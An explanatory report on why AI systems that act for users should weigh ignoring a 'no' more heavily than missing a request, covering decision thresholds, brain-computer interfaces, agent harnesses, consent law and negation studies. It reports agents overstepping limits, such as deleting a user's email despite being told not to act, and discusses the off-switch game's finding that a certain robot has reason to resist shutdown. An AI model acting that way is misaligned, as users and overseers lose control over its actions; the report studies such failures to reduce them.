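# Missed refusals and missed requests: unequal error costs when AI systems infer what a user wants

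## What counts as a refusal, and how a system can miss one

AI systems increasingly act for people by sending messages, editing files and making bookings, and a few turn signals from a paralysed person's brain into words or mouse clicks. Such a system has to infer whether its user wants a given action from whatever the user says or does. It can make a mistake by acting when the user did not want it to, or by failing to act when the user did.

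Suppose a woman asks her phone's assistant to book a table for four on Friday at eight, then types "actually, leave it" while it is still searching for a free slot. If the assistant books the table anyway, she has a reservation she does not want and perhaps a deposit to recover. Suppose instead that she had been considering half past eight and types "actually, leave it at eight". If the assistant drops the request, she will arrive at the restaurant with three friends and no table.

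Either mistake can be the worse one. An unwanted reservation that she can cancel with one tap is less of a problem than a ruined evening. A large deposit might make the reservation the worse outcome, and if the task had been to delete old email or wire money to a builder, acting against her wishes could do irreversible harm. The cost ratio is the cost of acting against her wishes divided by the cost of failing to act on them. It affects how sure a system should be before it acts (its decision threshold).

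### Kinds of negative intent

A user has affirmative intent when she wants the system to take or continue an action, and negative intent when she does not. Negative intent takes several forms, which require quite different responses from the system.

The refusal of an offer is the easiest to honour. If the assistant asks whether it should also book a taxi and the user says no, the system doesn't have to do anything. A cancellation is harder because the work is already under way, so the system must stop it and may have to undo what it has done. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a manual page for an open-source AI agent, describes stopping work as "a different intent from redirecting future work", and OpenClaw has a separate command for it. A user can also take back only a detail ("forget the outdoor table, inside is fine"), and the job then continues without it. Retraction covers taking back either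 the whole request or part of it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test of web-browsing agents, uses the word more narrowly, only for dropping a detail, so an agent could do well on its retraction cases without ever having to abandon a task.

A standing limit forbids something until the user lifts it, such as "don't book anything until I've checked with my sister". *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a slightly wider class, called side constraints, which also includes lasting preferences such as how replies are worded. It defines a side constraint as one that leaves the task's goal unchanged, changes which ways of reaching it are acceptable, and stays in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope runs out. Standing limits are awkward because they persist, so a system can obey one many times and still break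 it later. In a case that Tom's Hardware reported, a user asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started wiping the inbox.

A user may also give no instruction at all. This is simple for a chat assistant, which does nothing until a message arrives. It is harder for a brain-computer interface, because the brain produces signals whether or not the user is trying to issue a command. Engineers call the periods when the user is not trying to issue one the no-control state. *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* gives the examples of a user who is idle, daydreaming, or thinking about lunch. According to *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection*, an interface that cannot detect this state will produce random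 output whenever the user pauses to think.

Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026), in *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, ran decoding software that worked well for one woman during the day on 86 hours of recordings from nights when she was not using the device. It produced 245 unintended clicks an hour. She had not refused anything during those hours, but she wanted no clicks, so each one counts as a failure to respect negative intent. One remedy is for the system to produce no output until the user unlocks it. The experimental system in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, which decodes words that people only think, gives the user a keyword that unlocks decoding.

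A refusal doesn't need the word "no". "Leave it" can be a refusal without any negative word, and "don't forget to book the table" is a request that contains one. A system that checked only for negative words would miss the first and mistake the second for a refusal. The wording also varies by language. *From No to Know* (Vatsa, Bharati and colleagues, 2025) describes sixteen kinds of negation that AI models need to handle, including prohibitions, which English forms with "don't" and Turkish can form with a verb ending (*gitme*, "don't go").

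### The two errors and their names

Setting what the user wants against what the system does gives four outcomes.

| | The system acts | The system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wants the action** (affirmative intent) | Correct: she has her table | Missed request: she turns up and has no table |
| **The user does not want the action** (negative intent) | Missed refusal: she has a booking she called off | Correct: no booking |

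What a person wanted (the rows) is harder to establish than what the assistant did (the columns), because anyone can check whether the assistant made a booking, but a person's wishes are private. *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* describes two workarounds from brain-signal research, in which either the system tells the user when to issue a command or the user reports immediately whether the system responded correctly. Designers of tests for language models often avoid the problem by writing the user's wishes themselves.

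Most fields would call the two errors false positives and false negatives, and here those words cause trouble. For people who build brain-computer interfaces, a positive is an activation. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t put words in my mouth*, accordingly count as a false positive any output that the user was not trying to produce. For people who build permission checks, which inspect an agent's actions before they run, a positive is a block. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of such a check by the company that develops the Claude models, a false positive is a harmless action that the check stopped, and a dangerous action that slips through is a false negative. An unwanted action is therefore a false positive in a neurology journal and, roughly, a false negative on a software company's engineering blog. (Only roughly, because the check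 looks for danger, and plenty of harmless actions are unwanted too.)

The names in the table mean the same thing in every field, and this report uses them from here on instead of the older pair. A missed refusal means that the system acts, or keeps acting, when the user does not want it to. A missed request means that the system does not act when the user wants it to.

### Assistants, brain-computer interfaces and agents

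A dialogue assistant is a chatbot or voice assistant. Current ones use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, to generate a reply to the user's message. Some can also set an alarm or reserve a table. The user and the system take turns, so the user has a chance to object before the system does anything else.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and translates it into commands for a computer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a BCI that a man with paralysis from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) used at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. Surgeons had placed four small arrays of electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software called a decoder turns the signals into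 probable speech sounds and then into words on a screen. Two more decoders let him move a cursor and click by imagining hand movements. The speech decoder runs continuously in the background, so it has to detect whether he is trying to speak.

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two nested loops. In the outer loop, the software waits for a message from the user. In the inner loop, it sends the model the session so far, and the model responds with a request to use a tool, for instance to delete an email. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the session and calls the model again. The inner loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A single user message can set off dozens of these rounds, so a great deal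 may happen before the user's next turn.

The model only produces text, so it can't delete anything itself. The ordinary software around it, called the harness or scaffold, passes it messages, runs its tool calls and can block them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now blocks some tool calls by default on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the harness sends tool calls through a classifier that checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user for approval.

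### Four stages at which a refusal can get lost

A "no" takes effect only if the system receives it in time (delivery), interprets it correctly (recognition), remembers it for as long as it applies (retention) and complies with it (execution).

Delivery fails if "actually, leave it" arrives after the assistant has submitted the reservation form, however well the model understands the words. With agents, settings partly determine when the model sees a message. GitHub's documentation for developers who build on its Copilot agent describes two ways to handle a message sent while the agent is busy. By default the message joins a queue, and the model sees it only after the current turn has finished. In the other mode the harness inserts the message before the next call to the model, though a tool call already running still finishes. OpenClaw inserts messages mid-run by default and also lets an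 ordinary running call finish; if the model has asked for several calls in parallel, they all run. Its developers also warn that a typed request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". The dedicated stop command takes a separate path and reports the actual outcome.

Recognition fails if the assistant takes "leave it" to mean that the booking should stay as it is. Anthropic's engineers describe a more alarming case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent correctly identified the request as a cancellation but guessed which job the user meant. A BCI can make the same kind of error when the user has given no instruction. Schippers and colleagues trained decoders on brain activity recorded while people produced syllables, and found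 that the decoders could also respond when those people were only listening to someone else.

Retention fails if the user says on Monday "don't book anything without asking me" and by Thursday the instruction is no longer in the text the model reads. A common cause in agents is context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long session outgrows it. When the window is nearly full, the harness asks a model to summarise the session, then replaces the conversation in the model's input with the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this typically happens when the window is 90 to 95 percent full.

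The full record often still exists in storage, but the model no longer sees it. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, harnesses do not write a fresh summary from the full record each time because doing so would be slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one such summary would cost about $13 with the model Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes to generate. Instead, each new summary builds on the previous one, so an instruction left out of one summary is unlikely to reappear in later ones.

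Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, loses prohibitions more often than requests. Salle and colleagues used language models to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions, and had a model judge which of them survived into the next summary. The summaries omitted 6.2 percent of the descriptions of features to build and 36.8 percent of the statements of what not to do or touch. The researchers hypothesize that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the prohibitions. The agent can also rediscover a half-built feature from the files, but not an instruction like "Don't touch the payments code" unless the user wrote it down. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code advises users to put rules that must survive compaction in the project's main instruction file.

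Execution fails if the assistant replies "understood, I won't book anything" and then books. An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps separate this from forgetting. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 OpenAI model well behind today's best, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, the agent received a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and it deleted email in 30 of the sessions. The summary had left out the limit in 28 of those 30, so most of them look like retention failures. But when the researchers restated the limit in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

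Forgetting cannot explain those 13 cases, and it is unclear whether disobedience does. The agent may have understood the limit and gone ahead anyway, or it may have mistaken the prompt to continue for the permission it was waiting for, which would be an error of recognition. The emptied mailbox doesn't show which of these happened. A harness that blocked the delete command would have prevented the deletion in either case.

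## The theory: when a missed refusal should count for more

A harness that blocked every delete command would also have blocked any deletions that the user later approved. Most safeguards against missed refusals cause some missed requests, so a designer has to decide how many missed requests to accept for each missed refusal prevented. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can answer this once someone has specified how bad each error is.

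### How sure a system should be before it acts

Suppose the restaurant assistant reads "actually, leave it" and estimates that the probability that its user still wants the table is p. If it books, there is a 1 − p chance of a missed refusal, which costs M, so the expected cost of booking is (1 − p)M. If it holds back, there is a p chance of a missed request, which costs R, so the expected cost is pR. Booking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)M is less than pR, which rearranges to:

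p > M / (M + R)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, M/R, so doubling both costs doesn't change it. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the assistant should do whatever she is more likely to want. If a missed refusal costs 100 and a missed request costs 5, the threshold is 100/105, or about 0.952. The assistant should then leave the table unbooked even if it is 90 percent sure that she wants it.

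This formula is standard in cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with unequal error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version and pointed out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Elkan's figures for the bank also show that the threshold rises with the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys a customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those numbers, the bank should approve a $50 payment if it is at least 77 percent sure it is legitimate, but it should be about 98 percent sure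 before approving a $5,000 payment.

A designer can easily get the costs wrong by counting something twice. For example, a designer who records a successful booking as a gain of 5 and a missing one as a loss of 5 has unintentionally set R to 10. To avoid this, Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation just before the decision.

The formula also assumes that p is accurate. A system that reports 99 percent confidence but is right only 95 percent of the time will cause five times as many missed refusals as its designer expected. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tends to rank cases in the right order. Elkan advises finding a working threshold for such a classifier by experiment.

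### When to ask

Two years earlier, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) had applied the same reasoning to software that guesses what its user wants. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

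Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of what the user wants and what the system does. The threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value, and it shifts with the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when they are concentrating on another task, so the threshold should rise. A rushed user loses more when the program fails to help, so the threshold should fall.

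The system can also ask the user, at a cost of q for the interruption. Take M = 100, R = 5 and q = 1, and assume for now that the user's answer reveals what they want. Acting has a lower expected cost than asking when (1 − p) × 100 is less than 1, so the system should act without asking only if p is above 0.99. Doing nothing has a lower expected cost than asking when p × 5 is less than 1, so the system should do nothing if p is below 0.20. In between, it should ask.

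| Probability that the user wants the action | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Act |
| 0.20 to 0.99 | Ask |
| Below 0.20 | Do nothing |

In general, the upper boundary is 1 − q/M and the lower one is q/R. As q increases, the boundaries move towards each other and meet at q = MR/(M + R), which is about 4.76 here. Above that value, the system should never ask, and the single threshold of 0.952 applies again.

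The system can also misread the user's answers. Suppose it misreads 2 percent of them, in either direction. The upper boundary hardly moves (from 0.99 to about 0.989), but the lower one rises from 0.20 to about 0.43. A user who probably doesn't want the action is safe while the system does nothing, but asking her creates a small chance that it will take her "no" for a "yes". Because a missed refusal is so much worse than a missed request here, even that small chance can outweigh the benefit of asking. A system that handles refusals badly should therefore ask fewer questions about actions that the user probably doesn't want.

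If the user didn't reply, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. In effect it treated silence as a refusal, which is sensible when missing a refusal is worse than missing a request.

Some of Horvitz's other principles make errors less harmful. Users should have an efficient way to start or end the service themselves, because a system working from guesses will sometimes guess wrong. An uncertain system should also do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A restaurant assistant could put a free hold on the table instead of paying a deposit.

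### Why accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right, counts every error equally. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which aim for accuracy, therefore have an implicit threshold of 0.5. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn also defaults to 0.5, though its developers warn in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* that this is "most likely not optimal".

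The difference matters most when refusals are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 replies, of which 50 are refusals and 950 are requests. Its designer can choose between two filters that flag likely refusals. The assistant holds back whenever the filter flags a reply. The relaxed filter catches 80 percent of refusals and wrongly flags 1 percent of requests. The strict filter catches 95 percent of refusals but wrongly flags 10 percent of requests. The costs are again 100 for a missed refusal and 5 for a missed request.

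| | Missed refusals | Missed requests | Total errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 5,000 |
| Relaxed filter | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 98.05% | 1,047.5 |
| Strict filter | 2.5 | 95 | 97.5 | 90.25% | 725 |

The strict filter makes five times as many errors as the relaxed one, but its total is about 31 percent lower when errors are weighted by severity. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the relaxed filter, and would even prefer no filter to the strict one. With no filter, an assistant would ignore every refusal and be right 95 percent of the time, but its weighted total would be nearly seven times that of the strict filter.

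The strict filter prevents 7.5 missed refusals but adds 85.5 missed requests, so it is the better choice only if a missed refusal is more than 11.4 times as bad as a missed request. With the original error costs, the relaxed filter also becomes the better choice once refusals make up less than about 2.9 percent of replies.

The strict filter flags 142.5 replies, and two thirds of them are really requests, a share well inside the range where asking the user is worthwhile. If the assistant asks about each flagged reply instead of dropping it, and the answers settle whether the reply was a request or a refusal, the total cost falls from 725 to 392.5. The relaxed filter gains nothing from asking, because about four in five of the replies it flags really are refusals.

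Base rates also affect how to read a classifier's probabilities. LookOut's developers first trained it on about 500 emails that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Suppose that only one email in ten calls for the calendar in a real inbox. Elkan's formula corrects the classifier's estimate for this difference, provided that each kind of email otherwise looks the same as it did in training. With these numbers, an estimate of 90 percent becomes 50 percent. Likewise, the formula raises the estimated probability of a refusal when a system is trained on data with few refusals and then used where they are common. Refusals may be common among messages that arrive halfway through a job, since many people interrupt because they want something to stop or change.

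Because of this, a single accuracy figure from a test is little help in predicting how much a system's errors would harm its users. They would need to know how often it misses refusals, how often it misses requests, and how common refusals are in their own use.

### What makes one error worse than the other

How much worse a missed refusal is than a missed request depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action, and nothing above shows that the ratio is actually 20 to 1. If an unwanted booking with free cancellation has a weight of 1 and a missing booking has a weight of 5, the threshold is only 0.17, and the assistant should book when in doubt. For a wire transfer, M may be hundreds of times R. An assistant therefore needs different thresholds for different tools, because a single threshold will be wrong for most of them.

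Who bears the harm also matters. Elkan's bank prices a refused customer's annoyance at $20, but a customer who can't pay for a hotel room late at night might put it much higher. The company behind an assistant has a similar bias. It notices missed requests because users complain that the product doesn't work, while the harm from an unwanted transfer may fall mostly on the user. Errors can also affect other people. If an agent sends an email that its user had decided against, no later command can undo the recipient's having read it.

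A missed request often does little harm because the user can repeat it. But she has to know that the system missed it, and the woman with three hungry friends finds out only when she reaches the restaurant. If the assistant had told her on Monday that it hadn't booked anything, R would have been a few seconds of typing. Repeating a refusal helps only while the action can still be stopped. Holding back usually leaves both options open for a time, and acting often removes one. This is probably the most general reason to expect missed refusals to do more harm.

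People also have an interest in running their own affairs, whatever the outcome. If the woman calls off the dinner and the assistant books it anyway, it has overruled her about her own plans, even if everyone enjoys the evening. That belongs in M, though there is no obvious way to put a number on it, because leaving it out in effect sets it to zero.

Respect for people's control over their own affairs can also be a reason to act, and sometimes a missed request is worse than a missed refusal. Suppose somebody who has collapsed at home tries to get a phone to call an ambulance. A mistaken call wastes some of a dispatcher's time, while failing to call could be fatal. With M = 5 for the mistaken call and R = 100 for the missed one, the threshold drops to about 0.048, so the phone should call even if the request is probably a misunderstanding. It could ask first if asking would do little harm,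 but silence would no longer be a good reason to hold back, since the caller may have lost consciousness.

A person with severe paralysis who communicates through a BCI may be in a similar position. If the device misses her attempts to speak or click, she may have no other quick way to repeat herself or call someone over. A decoder could avoid nearly all unintended output by missing many of her real attempts, but that would take away the control the device was meant to restore. The right ratio still depends on the command. She can delete a stray letter, but an unintended message sent in her name could do lasting damage. Engineers can make the ratio an adjustable setting in the decoder.

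### Should a system stop if it thinks the user is wrong?

The threshold formula concerns what the user wants. A capable system might fully understand that she wants it to stop and still conclude that she is making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this situation using a simple model of a person and a robot.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without asking her, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. It can also tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. She knows whether the action's value to her is positive or negative, and how large it is, but the robot does not, which is why *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the model as a game of incomplete information.

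If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad. Suppose it assigns a 99 percent chance to the action being worth 5 to her and a 1 percent chance to it leaving her worse off by 100. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95. Waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, because she will block the action in the bad case. The robot should therefore give up as much as 1 for the chance to be stopped. This is the earlier result about asking in another form, since with the same payoffs, a question that lowered the payoff by 1 was worthwhile up to a probability of 0.99.

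The argument depends on the robot treating a stop as information about what is good for the person. If it assumes the off switch goes off at random, waiting for her decision is no better than the better of its other two choices, acting at once or switching itself off. A robot that is certain about the value of its action also has nothing to learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot has a reason to resist being switched off unless it believes that she never makes a mistake.

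Human error weakens this result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. In their model, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as the person becomes more error-prone or the robot becomes more certain.

If we assume more simply that the person makes the wrong choice at some fixed rate, waiting in the example above remains the better option until that rate reaches about 17 percent. Pressing the wrong button and being misheard by the robot have the same effect, so a reliable way of saying "stop" makes deferring to her more worthwhile.

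Whether the robot should stop depends largely on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that she errs 5 percent of the time and has just told the robot to stop. Because the robot started out 99 percent confident that the action would be good for her, Bayes' rule still gives an 84 percent chance that it would be. That is below the threshold of 95.2 percent, so the robot should stop even though it thinks she is probably wrong. If the two errors were equally bad, it should go ahead.

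This gives the robot a reason to comply in that case, which is weaker than a rule that it should always comply. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argued that such a rule is limiting, because a robot that follows every order can't make better decisions than the person giving the orders. They compared this robot with one that uses a person's orders as evidence about her preferences, then does whatever best fits those preferences. They proved that the best possible robot of the second type never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person never errs.

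In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot that inferred preferences became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best choice. It eventually gained the most from disobeying people who made the most mistakes, although it took longer to learn what they wanted.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves something out disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose the restaurant assistant's model includes price, distance and time of day, but not friendships, and its user cancels the dinner because two of the guests have fallen out. No preferences about price, distance and time would explain cancelling a cheap table nearby at a convenient hour, so the assistant would treat the cancellation as a mistake and keep the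 booking.

Including too many considerations in the model is safer than including too few, since irrelevant ones make the robot more obedient and it still does better than a robot that obeys blindly. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. That seems right for assistants and agents too, because users often call something off for reasons they never mentioned.

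Their model treats an order to stop like any other order, but the cost ratio is a reason to treat it differently. Questioning a request usually risks R, while overriding a refusal usually risks M. A system could therefore have some freedom to question or decline requests, but far less to continue after the user says no. There are exceptions when stopping is itself dangerous. If a passenger shouts "stop" on a motorway, the car should find somewhere safe to pull over.

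### What consent law suggests about the weights

Lawmakers have already weighed similar errors in deciding what a company must do when someone withdraws consent. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, so in that respect it resembles a cancellation that stops the work without undoing it.

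The GDPR also requires a clear affirmative act for consent, so a company can't rely on silence. It must let people withdraw consent easily at any time. Together, these rules set a high threshold for acting. Applied to an assistant, the principle would mean that a user who can start a task with one tap shouldn't have to search through three menus to stop it.

American law on automated calls and texts has moved in a different direction. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires callers to have consent for many of these messages. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, said that people could revoke consent in any reasonable manner, not just by the caller's preferred method. This made the caller responsible for recognising a refusal. In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule that a "stop" reply to one type of message would end all automated messages from that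 caller that needed consent. It has twice postponed this "revoke all" requirement, most recently until January 31, 2027.

It has since changed course on both points. According to a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, the FCC released an order on October 1, 2026, effective November 25. Callers can now designate an exclusive way for people to revoke consent, as long as they disclose it clearly in the call or text. The options are a voice or keypad option during the call, a reply containing one of a few standard words, or a website or phone number. Callers who don't designate a method must still honour a refusal made in any reasonable way.

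The FCC explained its reasoning in a September draft of the order. According to its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), companies under the older standard often had to process unusual refusals by hand, which was slow and costly. Some industry groups also complained that people who wanted to sue were deliberately wording refusals so that automated systems would miss them. Consumer groups supported letting callers choose a single method if it was easy and automated. Under the new rule, callers will miss some informal refusals in exchange for a channel that should work reliably.

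The order also narrows what a refusal covers, in a way that fits the relative harm of the two errors well. If someone replies "stop" to an advertisement, she revokes consent to all automated marketing from that caller. If she replies "stop" to an informational message, such as a payment reminder, the caller may apply the refusal only to that category. The FCC was concerned that someone tired of payment reminders could otherwise unknowingly lose fraud alerts or notices of power cuts. A broad reading of her refusal is safe for advertisements because missing one does her almost no harm, while missing a fraud alert could harm her a lot.

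It is less settled what should happen when a refusal is ambiguous and the person doesn't answer a follow-up question. CompliancePoint's *FCC Delays “Revoke-All” Again* explains that under the earlier rule, a business that asked what a customer's "stop" covered and got no reply had to end all messages that needed consent. In its September draft, the FCC proposed to ask for comments on whether treating silence this way is too broad. It also raised the possibility of shortening the time callers have to honour a refusal, currently up to ten business days. That delay might be tolerable for text messages, but an AI agent could finish deleting an inbox in minutes.

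The standard words that callers can insist on are "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe". A customer who texted "leave it" to a company that accepted only those words would not have revoked consent. The case for a fixed list rests largely on the effort of interpreting other replies, and it is weaker for an assistant whose main selling point is that it understands ordinary language.

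## Controlled tests: how language models handle "not"

An assistant that lets users refuse in ordinary language has to process words such as "not", "don't" and "never". Researchers test this by giving a language model two versions of a sentence that differ only in the negation, then comparing how well it does on each. Most of these tests use trivia, logic puzzles or moral dilemmas, and only some use instructions.

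Language models handled "not" poorly in early tests. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues had models finish sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a type of ..." and scored how strongly the models favoured words that made the sentence false, such as "painkiller". Larger models did worse, with an error score of 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

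Training models to follow instructions helped with some tasks. In one test of whether a negated sentence followed from another, GPT-3 was right 27 percent of the time, while InstructGPT, a version with this training, was right 64 percent of the time. But InstructGPT was no better at finishing the sentences. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well on some of the hard examples in a small trial.

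### Repeating the excluded answer

Nearly all assistants now use instruction-trained models, but the problem persists. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing test sets covering facts, reasoning and images. One prompt might be "What is the capital of Spain?" and its partner "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city but Madrid is a good answer. Other versions used "isn't", "never" or "by no means".

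For each plain question a model answered correctly, the researchers checked whether its answer changed when they added the negation. The eight models repeated the original answer in 37 to 71 percent of these cases.

| Model | Repeated the original answer | Changed answers that were of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
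| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent commercial models, though not the strongest available. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models repeated their answer less often, the opposite of the 2023 trend, which came from a different test. When models changed their answer, they nearly always named the right kind of thing, such as another city.

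Models were more likely to repeat an answer when the question was negated if they were more confident in that answer. This is odd, because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to avoid saying Madrid. Models also tended to have a stock answer to negated questions. If a model usually says "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a country's capital, it will usually be right when the country is Spain but wrong when it is France.

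GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, also judged the answers. Its verdicts on a sample matched the majority view of three human annotators 96 percent of the time, so the judging is unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Why the answer doesn't change

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from one word's position to another, and neurons transform it. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next word. Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through four of the open models by swapping internal activity between the two versions of a question. They concentrated on Gemma 3 12B.

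By the middle layers, "not" had shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting that shift brought back the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases. The shift weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid"), causes other heads to add support for the whole category (cities), and causes certain neurons to promote the model's usual choice from that category ("Paris"). Nothing in this process reliably checks that the usual choice differs from the answer to be excluded. Research suggests that people do something closer to this check, first working out what a sentence denies and then using that to decide what to rule out.

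When a model repeated its answer, the same changes had usually occurred but were too weak. The share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent in successful cases, but only from 38 to 17 percent in failures. Doubling the neurons' contribution changed the answer in about 41 percent of the failures.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar gap between what happens inside a model and what it outputs. They measured accuracy and sensitivity. Suppose a model completing "An animal that is an amphibian is a ..." gives "frog" a score of 9 and "mammal" a score of 3. With "not" added, "frog" gets 7 and "mammal" gets 5. The model fails on accuracy because "frog" still scores higher, but it passes on sensitivity because the scores moved in the right direction, reducing the lead of "frog" from 6 to 2.

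Across 648 pairs of prompts, six open models answered 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts correctly and 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, where random guessing would score 50 percent. The models almost always responded to "not" (sensitivity was 95 to 98 percent), but the response was often too small to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with the topic whether or not the sentence negates it. Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 percent. On this account, the model successfully corrects for the negation, but a shortcut overrides the correction. Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction can be too weak or can favour the wrong answer. Both explanations could be true, since blocking the shortcut still left about a third of the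 answers wrong.

Both explanations come from studies of fairly small models. The two that Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were also base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. If the models behind today's assistants work similarly, a model that gets a "not" wrong may have registered the word but produced the expected output anyway.

### Training a stronger correction

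Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word.) Training a model to say "Paris" whenever it sees a negated question about capitals would only give it another stock answer. ALiT instead exaggerates the change that the model already makes when it reads "not". The target scores for each pair of questions are:

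target = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

When β is 1, the target is what the model already does. ALiT uses the smallest β ≥ 1 that puts another answer ahead of the original by a required margin. This margin is proportional to the original answer's lead on the plain question, so more confident answers get a stronger correction.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and they score 8 and 7 on the negated one. If the required margin is half of Madrid's original 4-point lead, Paris must finish 2 points ahead on the negated question. Taking 2 points from Madrid and giving 1 to Paris produces target scores of 6 and 8. The model then learns to match the probabilities that these scores imply, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

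The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one set of facts. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on new questions from that set, and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on the other five sets. The model's average on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.7.

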